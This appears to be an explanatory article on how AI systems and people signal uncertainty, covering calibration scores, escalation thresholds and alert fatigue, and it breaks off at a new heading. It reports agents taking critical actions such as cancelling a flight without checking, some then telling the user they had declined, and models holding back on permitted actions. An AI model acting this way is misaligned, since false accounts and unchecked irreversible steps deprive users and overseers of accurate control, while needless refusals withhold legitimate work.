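# Communicating uncertainty when people and AI systems work together

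## What an uncertainty signal is and what makes it calibrated

When a person and an AI system work together, communicating uncertainty means marking the parts of the work that may be wrong so that someone looks at them before they are accepted. The AI system may be a chatbot that answers one question at a time, or an agent, which is a language model that plans, calls tools such as search engines and databases, and takes many steps before it returns a result. An uncertainty signal, or flag, is any mark, number or wording that shows the next reader how likely a piece of work is to be wrong, or why it is in doubt. Examples include "60%" written beside a figure, a yellow cell, and a note that the 2023 report was missing and the figure comes from a press release.

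An AI agent can produce more in an hour than a person can verify in a day, so the reviewer who decides whether to accept the work checks some of it and trusts the rest. Uncertainty flags matter because the number of errors that survive depends largely on which part the reviewer checks.

### The stages of a joint task

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to copy 200 figures from a stack of company reports into a spreadsheet. The task has four stages: the request, in which the analyst says what she wants; the work itself; the handover, in which the assistant delivers the spreadsheet with some account of how the job went; and the review, in which the analyst or someone else accepts the result or sends it back. At every stage, both the person and the assistant can have doubts to convey to the other.

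| Stage | What the person can signal | What the AI system can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She is unsure whether she needs original or restated figures | A question about which figures she wants (clarification); a warning that it reads scanned tables badly |
| Work | A worry about a step she is watching | Two reports that disagree; a decision it passes to a person instead of acting on it (escalation) |
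| Handover | Warnings for whoever takes over a half-finished job | A confidence for each figure; a list of what it did not find |
| Review | Which flags proved right; doubts for the next user of the figures | Answers to questions about a doubtful figure |

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sorts communication difficulties by direction, from agent to user or from user to agent, and by whether the exchange happens before, during or after the agent's run. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which handover notes were more useful when they combined the outgoing workers' own reports with the system's records than when they drew on either alone. The workers' reports also included strategy and warnings that a reconstruction of the task's current state leaves out.

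An uncertainty flag can fail at several points. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) names four abilities that have to work together. The AI system must identify its doubt and communicate it, and the person must recognise the doubt and act on it. The rest of this section mostly covers the first two, because a misplaced flag is of little use to the person.

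### Calibration, discrimination and two scores

A source of confidence is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of cases that turn out right. Of all the claims it gives 80%, about 80% are correct, and the same holds at every other level:

Pr(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Overconfidence is stated confidence above actual accuracy. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates right items from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

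Two scores put numbers on all this. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It groups items into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

The result shifts with the number and width of the bins, so an ECE without its binning is hard to compare with another.

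The Brier score needs no bins. For each item, take the stated confidence c, subtract 1 if the item is right or 0 if it is wrong, square the difference, and average over all n items:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right item and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better. The score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that no forecaster could game. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he really believes. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only 0 and 1 without the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself". His version summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2, while the form above ranges from 0 to 1.

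The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and it is possible to take the mixture apart. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, recall a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate term

Miscalibration is zero for a perfectly calibrated source. Resolution improves the score when the source sorts items into groups whose accuracy differs. The base-rate term depends only on the share of items that are right, so the source's stated confidence can't change it. All of these scores require items already known to be right or wrong, so a team has to audit past work before it can trust the flags on new work.

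### Three assistants and 200 figures

In the spreadsheet example, 20 of the 200 figures are wrong, and nobody knows which. The reviewer has time to check 40 figures against the reports, and she catches every error among them. Three assistants produce equally accurate work and differ only in the confidence they attach to it.

Assistant A gives every figure 95% confidence, but only 90% of the figures are correct, so it is overconfident by five percentage points. Because the confidence is the same for every figure, the reviewer picks 40 to check at random. On average, she finds 4 of the 20 errors and leaves 16 in the spreadsheet. The assistant's Brier score is (180 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) ÷ 200, which is 0.0925.

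Assistant C puts 90% on every figure and is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer gets the same result as she did with A. She checks 40 figures at random, finds about 4 errors and misses about 16. The Brier score improves slightly, to 0.09.

Assistant B splits the figures into two groups. It gives 160 of them a 97.5% chance of being correct, and 4 of these are wrong. It gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 16 of these are wrong. Both percentages match the share of figures that are correct (156 of 160 is 97.5%, and 24 of 40 is 60%), so B is calibrated too. This time the reviewer knows to use her 40 checks on the 60% group. She finds 16 errors and misses 4. B's Brier score is 0.0675.

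| Assistant | Stated confidence | Errors found | Errors left | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all 200 | about 4 | about 16 | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.50 |
| B | 97.5% on 160, 60% on 40 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.83 |
| C | 90% on all 200 | about 4 | about 16 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |

In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, B's advantage comes from resolution. The base-rate term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three. Miscalibration adds 0.0025 to A's score. C has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score stays at 0.09. Resolution lowers B's score by 0.0225, nine times the improvement A would get from correcting its overconfidence. B and C would have the same ECE, because ECE doesn't measure resolution.

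A's work is merely confident collaboration because the assurance that comes with it does not vary with how likely each part is to be right. The same is true of C's work, though less obviously. C's 90% is accurate for the batch as a whole but does not help a reviewer tell which figures are more likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same argument about language: a model that hedges every answer equally may match its overall error rate without helping the reader decide which answers to rely on. Brier had already warned forecasters that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish how useful the forecasts are. To help a reviewer, calibrated collaboration needs confidence that matches accuracy overall and is higher for the parts more likely to be right.

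Calibration matters even when the ranking stays the same. If B gave 99% confidence to the 160 figures and 90% to the 40, its sorting would not change, but its ECE would be 0.072, worse than A's. A reviewer with time for exactly 40 checks would lose nothing, since the same 40 figures would still be at the bottom of the list. But a reviewer deciding how many checks to make would expect 4 errors among those 40, when there are actually 16, and might decide not to check them. Reviewers need discrimination to decide which items to check first, and calibration to decide whether to check them at all, given the effort involved and the consequences of missed errors. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the same distinction for models that choose among several lines of reasoning on one question, where confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones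 is more useful than confidence that is accurate on average.

In current systems too, better calibration does not guarantee that confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. GPT-5.4's confidence before solving was much better calibrated on 750 trivia questions (ECE 0.195) than on 500 mathematics problems (ECE 0.381), but it separated right from wrong answers less well on trivia (AUROC 0.567, against 0.719 on mathematics). Using that confidence to decide which trivia answers to check would have been close to choosing at random. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which compares models' confidence in English and African languages, concludes that calibration results alone do not show whether confidence is fit for deciding which questions a model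 should hand over.

B's AUROC of 0.83 is near the top of the range researchers report. Yona and colleagues collected published values for factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model with a 25% error rate that withholds doubtful answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model withholds 52% of its correct answers, and at 0.85, about 28%. These losses are a good reason to flag doubtful work instead of suppressing it. If B had left out its 40 doubtful figures, the analyst would have lost 24 correct ones.

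Poelitz and colleagues studied an AI system similar to Assistant A. In their puzzle, a person describes pieces, and the system picks them and places them on a board the person cannot see. The model assigned its moves an average probability of 0.97, but 53% of them were right. The researchers then showed recorded turns to 210 people and asked whether the system had chosen the intended piece. With the system's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and told right from wrong no better than chance. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and also an expression of doubt when they knew the placement was wrong. People then accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

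The 36% figure comes from hedges placed using the correct answers, which no working system has. When the researchers placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated wrong moves from right ones only weakly (AUROC about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Participants judged recordings and had no live task at stake, so the percentages may not apply in an office. The difference between well-placed and poorly placed hedges is harder to dismiss, because the wording was the same in both cases.

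A reviewer can also end up with a poorer sense of when a model is likely to be wrong than the model's own confidence would give. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models', and it was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models in the study when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence.

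### Five sources of doubt

The reviewer can tell from B's 60% where to look, but not what to do next, which depends on why the figure is doubtful. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty in agents' work, each with its own remedy, and she cannot tell from a single number which one applies.

Uncertainty can come from the request itself. If the analyst wrote "revenue" and a report gives revenue both with and without a business the company sold that year, either number is a fair reading of her instruction. More searching won't show which one she meant, but she can say in one sentence, so the agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that doubt early in a task should push an agent to seek information, and that the answers should then reduce the doubt before the agent commits to anything with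 serious consequences.

Systems' reported uncertainty reflects some kinds of ambiguity much better than others. In the puzzle experiments, errors rose from 0% to 77% as instructions went from over-specified to vague, and the models' reported uncertainty about which piece the person meant rose too. When the researchers kept the instructions the same but added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the reported uncertainty barely changed. The "revenue" case seems closer to the problem of similar pieces than to that of vague instructions, because the word is clear enough but matches two things on the page.

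When an AI system lacks a fact, the remedy is to look it up or, failing that, to pass the item to someone who knows. But the system's confidence is less well calibrated on topics it knows little about. When Kale translated standard questions into Marathi, an Indian language, calibration stayed much as it was in English, but it degraded substantially on 201 questions about local events that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. The unfamiliar facts did much more harm than the change of language. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent may waver because it does not know the right next step or because several next steps are equally good, and that present measures cannot distinguish the two. Flagging an agent that is wavering between equally good steps leads to an unnecessary check.

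Some uncertainty comes from the tools and data outside the model. The program that converts the reports to text may drop minus signs, a database may be out of date, or a search may return a draft instead of the final report. The assistant can then be right about what the tool returned but wrong about the company. Lin and colleagues observe that introspection on the model cannot estimate this kind of error, and a small experiment by Oh and colleagues supports this. They had one language model play a customer and another play the service agent, and compared the probabilities each assigned to the customer's messages. The two sets of probabilities differed markedly, so the probability an agent assigns to incoming information is a poor measure of how reliable that information is. The remedy is outside evidence, such as a repeated query or a second source for the figure.

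Errors inherited from earlier steps are harder to see, because each later step may be faultless. An assistant that overlooks "in thousands" at the top of a report will copy the digits correctly but understate every amount by a factor of a thousand. Longer tasks have more steps where an error can enter. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 50-step task about 61%, and a 100-step task about 37%.

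Those percentages hold only if the steps are independent, which is seldom true in real work. Take a dozen figures from one report, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 28%. If all twelve depend on one reading of the header, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 90%. Each figure's confidence is calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the twelve gives the right answer only in the first. Lin and colleagues prove that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole trajectory (the full sequence of steps an agent takes). They also measured the dependence between steps for two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores. For both models, a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier ones had, and multiplying the separate success rates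 understated how often a run stayed free of errors.

Correcting an inherited error means undoing the work back to the point where it went wrong and redoing it from there, the earlier the better. For the reviewer, one flag on the header is therefore more useful than twelve on the figures. Where several agents share the work, they also have to pass the flag along with the claim. Zhang and colleagues describe failures in which one agent passes on something uncertain and the next treats it as fact.

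False agreement is the source most likely to reassure a careful reviewer. Suppose she runs the extraction through several models and accepts every figure on which they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something close to this, with nine models from seven developers judging 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly for whether one followed from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people to serve as the standard. The number of effectively independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is

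effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

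The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models, so using better models may not solve the problem.

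Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives an even weaker signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Even so, agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and test in the study.

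To guard against false agreement, Lin and colleagues recommend weighting claims by the reliability of their source, bringing in an arbiter, and recording dissenting views so that a vote doesn't erase them. They also describe a test for agents that have communicated with one another, which works out how each agent would have voted without its neighbours' messages and discounts any vote that would have been different.

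## Deciding when a doubt is worth a reviewer's time

Checking a doubtful figure takes time, and many turn out to be right. A reviewer therefore needs an escalation threshold, the confidence level below which an item goes to a person. The threshold depends on how long a review takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is right, C the cost of reviewing it, and L the cost of an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that a review always finds the error if there is one. Reviewing the item then costs C whether it is right or wrong. Accepting it unseen costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when C < (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

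p < 1 − C ÷ L

An answer should go to review when its chance of being faulty exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss the review would prevent (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to review if a review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

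In the earlier spreadsheet, 20 of the 200 figures are wrong. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error takes 50 minutes to trace and repair later, the reviewer should check any figure with less than a 90% chance of being right (1 − 5 ÷ 50). Assistant B gave 160 figures a 97.5% chance and the other 40 a 60% chance, so the reviewer should check the 40 and accept the rest. Accepting a 60% figure adds 20 minutes of later work on average, four times as long as checking it. Accepting a 97.5% figure adds 1.25 minutes, a quarter of the time a check takes.

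| What the reviewer does | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks all 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks 40 at random | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Checks B's 40 doubtful figures | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The first three totals match because the batch as a whole is 90% correct, exactly at the threshold, so without flags it makes no difference how much she checks.

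A calibration error wastes time only when it moves an item across the threshold for checking. If B were overconfident about the 40 doubtful figures and gave them 92% instead of 60%, the reviewer would accept all 200 figures and lose 1,000 minutes to the 20 errors, which would remove the whole saving. Underconfidence can waste just as much time. If B gave the 160 good figures 85%, she would check everything. Giving the 40 doubtful figures 75% would do no harm, because she would still check them.

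In a real batch, where confidences span the whole range, almost any bias moves some items across the review threshold. Overstating every probability by five points, for example, has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 90% to 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a similar bound for agents that can hand over a task partway through, and identifies confident errors as the main danger because they suppress the most important escalations.

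Reviewers often have to guess how much time a check or an error will take up, but a rough guess may be enough. B's flags save time whenever the threshold lies between 60% and 97.5%. If a check takes 5 minutes, that range corresponds to an error that wastes between 12.5 and 200 minutes. If an error wastes less time than that, the reviewer should accept everything, and if it wastes more, she should check everything.

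### How models decide when to escalate

An agent often decides implicitly that a step doesn't need a person, by sending a message or changing a record without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight language models decide that a person is needed, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The four main tasks used recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

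Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and an accuracy signal, a sentence giving the success rate of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human. Most conditions used 250 cases, and those with extended reasoning used 50.

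Using the signal, the researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, so their fitted lines have them escalating most cases even at perfect accuracy. Some of the curves were not monotonic, which makes a single threshold a rough summary, but the differences between models are too large to be explained by the fit. By the cost rule, 53% suits work where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% suits work where it costs eleven times as much. Nobody had told the models anything about costs. A model with GPT-5-mini's threshold would have accepted all 40 of B's doubtful figures. Neither size nor architecture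 predicted which models would behave that way.

To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the signalled accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. This measure is indirect because it assumes that a model treats its own sense of accuracy the way it treats a stated figure. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. Overconfidence and a low threshold did not go together, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and still escalated most cases.

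The researchers then tried to correct the models' decisions by telling them in the prompt that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Under that ratio, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right and escalate when it is less likely than that. The researchers measured how often the decisions followed this rule.

| Model | Baseline | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
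|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped the Qwen model much. With more reasoning, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out.

Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalated if the result was above 1. The trained model made essentially every decision correctly, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This mattered little at extreme cost ratios, where almost any estimate leads to the same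 decision, but at a ratio of 4 only 48% to 68% of decisions were right. The model had learned to apply a rule to a supplied accuracy figure, which agents in ordinary work seldom receive.

### Stating the costs and enforcing the threshold

Newer models have replaced all eight. One way to test others is to state the scoring rule in the prompt and check whether they decline more questions as the penalty for errors rises. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, the same as in the spreadsheet example.

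*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) applied such a rule to 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered nearly every question.

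Wang and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't let the model decide whether to answer. They compared its stated confidence with the correct threshold and withheld the answer when the confidence was too low. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Every score remained below zero because the models were still overconfident, which an outside threshold doesn't correct.

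Confidence also has to be calibrated on the kind of work it will be used for. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, using an external threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions. On another set, with the threshold at 75%, this method did worse than a line in the prompt that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". However, that line raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%, and moving the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then changed the share by less than one percentage point. A team that measured only how often these models abstained would have thought them careful, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

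### Tests of more recent agents

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios. Each scenario describes an instruction and a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would not have, Claude Opus 4.8 in 40.3% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 25.3%. The ten models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have gone ahead. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so these numbers are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model is wrong.

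The larger problem appeared when Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The two settings differ in several ways, and the study doesn't show which difference caused the drop. But anyone who tests an agent by asking whether it would check with the user should expect it to check less often when it carries out the task.

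The same study found that the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100% when a written policy determined whether to act or ask. This agrees with the fine-tuning result, in that models apply a rule reliably when they have all the information it requires. One such rule is "Ask before deleting anything that cannot be restored." A numerical threshold such as "Ask when you are less than 90% sure" is better enforced by software outside the model, because the model does not have all the information needed to apply it.

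Escalation behaviour can also change from one version of a model to the next, so a threshold that a team has tuned for one version may not suit its successor. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made an unsafe recommendation or committed too early in about 21% of the guideline cases, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro also matched the guidelines less often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

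A model can be accurate overall and still miss cases it should escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) found that two small Qwen3 models made the right decision in 91% of straightforward episodes. Yet even when prompted to consider uncertainty, one missed 97% of the cases that required escalation and the other missed 46%. Some models chose a milder action instead. Llama 3.2 3B asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases it should have escalated, and escalated only 10%. The models' written reasons often mentioned the warning sign, even though the models then chose a milder action. These models are far smaller than the ones most companies would deploy, but the audit's method of counting missed escalations separately works for any model.

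### What the reviewer can add

The derivation assumed that a review always finds the error. That is reasonable for numbers copied out of a report, but much less so for a judgement such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The idea of declining to decide when confidence is low goes back to Chow (1970). *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when this approach is used to pass work to people, the cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the person. It credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with the remedy, learning to defer. Their method takes into account the person's likely accuracy as well as the model's, and adds a fixed penalty for each case it hands over.

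Passing an item on is worthwhile when the person's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than C ÷ L. With the spreadsheet's values of C and L, the gap has to be above ten percentage points. Suppose some doubtful figures come from a blurred scan, where the assistant is right 60% of the time and the analyst would be right 65% of the time. Sending her one of these saves 2.5 minutes on average but takes 5. Others come from a clear table with an unusual layout, where the assistant is right 85% of the time and she would be right 99% of the time. Sending her one of those also takes 5 minutes but saves 7 on average. She should check the figures from the table rather than those from the scan, even though the scan figures have lower confidence. The simple threshold is the special case in which the person is always right.

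Using this version requires a record of how well reviewers do on different kinds of item, and few teams keep one. A cruder test is whether the reviewer has access to anything the system lacked. A check can add information if she can open the original document or phone the company, but if she has only the same blurred scan, a better source would help more than a second reader.

Reviewers may also run out of time. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) notes that earlier work on deferral had neglected limited human capacity, and models human review as a queue. If 15 flagged items arrive each hour and each takes 5 minutes, one person falls 15 minutes further behind every hour, even if every item is worth checking. The threshold then has to come down until the flagged work fits the time available. Suppose the analyst has only 100 minutes for B's spreadsheet. She can check 20 of the 40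 doubtful figures, finds about 8 errors and leaves 12, which brings the total time to 700 minutes. Each further check would take 5 minutes and save 20, so it would be worth finding her more time.

When some errors do more harm than others, sorting a list by confidence alone puts the checks in the wrong order. A figure with 97.5% confidence that feeds the headline total may need checking before a 60% figure in a footnote. It is better to sort by expected loss per minute of checking. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the figure is correct and L is the loss if it is wrong.

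### Flags that come too late

How long an error takes to fix depends on when somebody finds it. A wrong figure takes 50 minutes to fix before the spreadsheet leaves the office, but might take 500 once a client has used it. The threshold for accepting a figure unchecked then rises to 99%, so all of B's 97.5% figures, which were safe to accept before, would need checking. The time to escalate is therefore just before a step that makes errors slower to fix. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score on the final answer comes too late for this, and that an agent needs to estimate at each step whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

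Agents often fail to hold back when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that made it wrong to go ahead. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

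In one task, the user wanted a flight cancelled and another booked, but the requirements for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined. Such cases are rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to check what the agent did. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the relevant runs on tasks that change something.

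More information would not have prevented most of these failures. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received evidence of it from a tool. The agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the faulty tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. In DelegationBench, by contrast, models judged actions without carrying them out, and making an action irreversible lowered every model's willingness to take it by 17 to 63 percentage points. A fixed stop before every irreversible step does not depend on the agent applying that judgement while it works.

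Stopping too early is also a risk, because the agent may have been about to succeed. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, where the agent hands over as soon as the expected loss from continuing exceeds that from deferring. In a first test with a small coding model and a larger one, handing over partway through an answer did better than waiting for the finished answer, at equal cost. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a rule for when to hand over, using features of the task and the run so far. With this rule, the system solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, against 137 when the handover always came at the same step. Nearby steps often worked equally well, so the timing does not have to be exact. Both studies passed work to a stronger model, which can pick up a half-finished task at once. A person has to read up on the task first, which favours fewer handovers,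 timed to natural breaks.

### The cost of too many flags

Flagging can be worthwhile even when most flags are false alarms. At the spreadsheet's ten-to-one cost ratio, checking a flagged group makes sense as long as more than 10% of its items are wrong. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one method with a 90% threshold referred 12.3% of questions for review, averaged over eleven models. Only 31.3% of those referrals coincided with an error by the ordinary method, but that is well above 10%, so at the same ratio they would justify the reviewer's time.

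That calculation treats each check as independent, but a reviewer who has opened thirty good items looks less carefully at the next. If B flagged 100 figures, adding 60 from the safe group, and the reviewer stayed fully alert, the total time would rise from 400 minutes to 625. If the longer list also lowered the share of errors she catches to 70%, the total would be nearly 890 minutes, and B would lose most of its advantage.

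The clearest evidence from AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before running commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for developers at work. These limitations don't explain the decline within sessions as easily.

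A permission request that appears for routine and dangerous commands alike has the same fault as Assistant C's uniform 90%, because users can't tell from it which commands need their attention. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. They were much less passive about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed. Attention may not account for the whole difference, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, but the difference still suggests asking users for fewer, larger decisions.

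Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, reports that clinicians override a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, ranging from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems. An override can be correct. At one medical centre in the review, doctors received 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant, so even an attentive doctor would have dismissed nearly all of them. The danger is that doctors will also dismiss the other four or so. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept it.

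Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to sort through, or they may grow used to seeing the same alert. Overload calls for fewer alerts in total, while habituation calls for fewer repeats. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) warns that fatigue from one type of alert can reduce responses to other types, so adding a noisy flag may make people respond less to flags that were working.

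It is less clear how many flags are too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference. The remedies listed in the review are ranking alerts by severity, asking for a written reason when someone overrides a serious one, and suppressing those that a particular prescriber always dismisses. Each has proved feasible at single hospitals. Suppression is risky because a prescriber who has stopped reading the alerts will dismiss the important ones too, and the software would learn to hide them.

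## Settling what is unclear before the work starts

An assistant copying figures from reports into a spreadsheet can get every digit right and still deliver the wrong spreadsheet because it misunderstood what the analyst wanted. Checking the figures against the reports won't reveal the mistake. Before the work starts, the assistant can prevent it by asking for clarification, or the analyst can by saying which parts of her brief she is unsure of.

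### When to ask and when to assume

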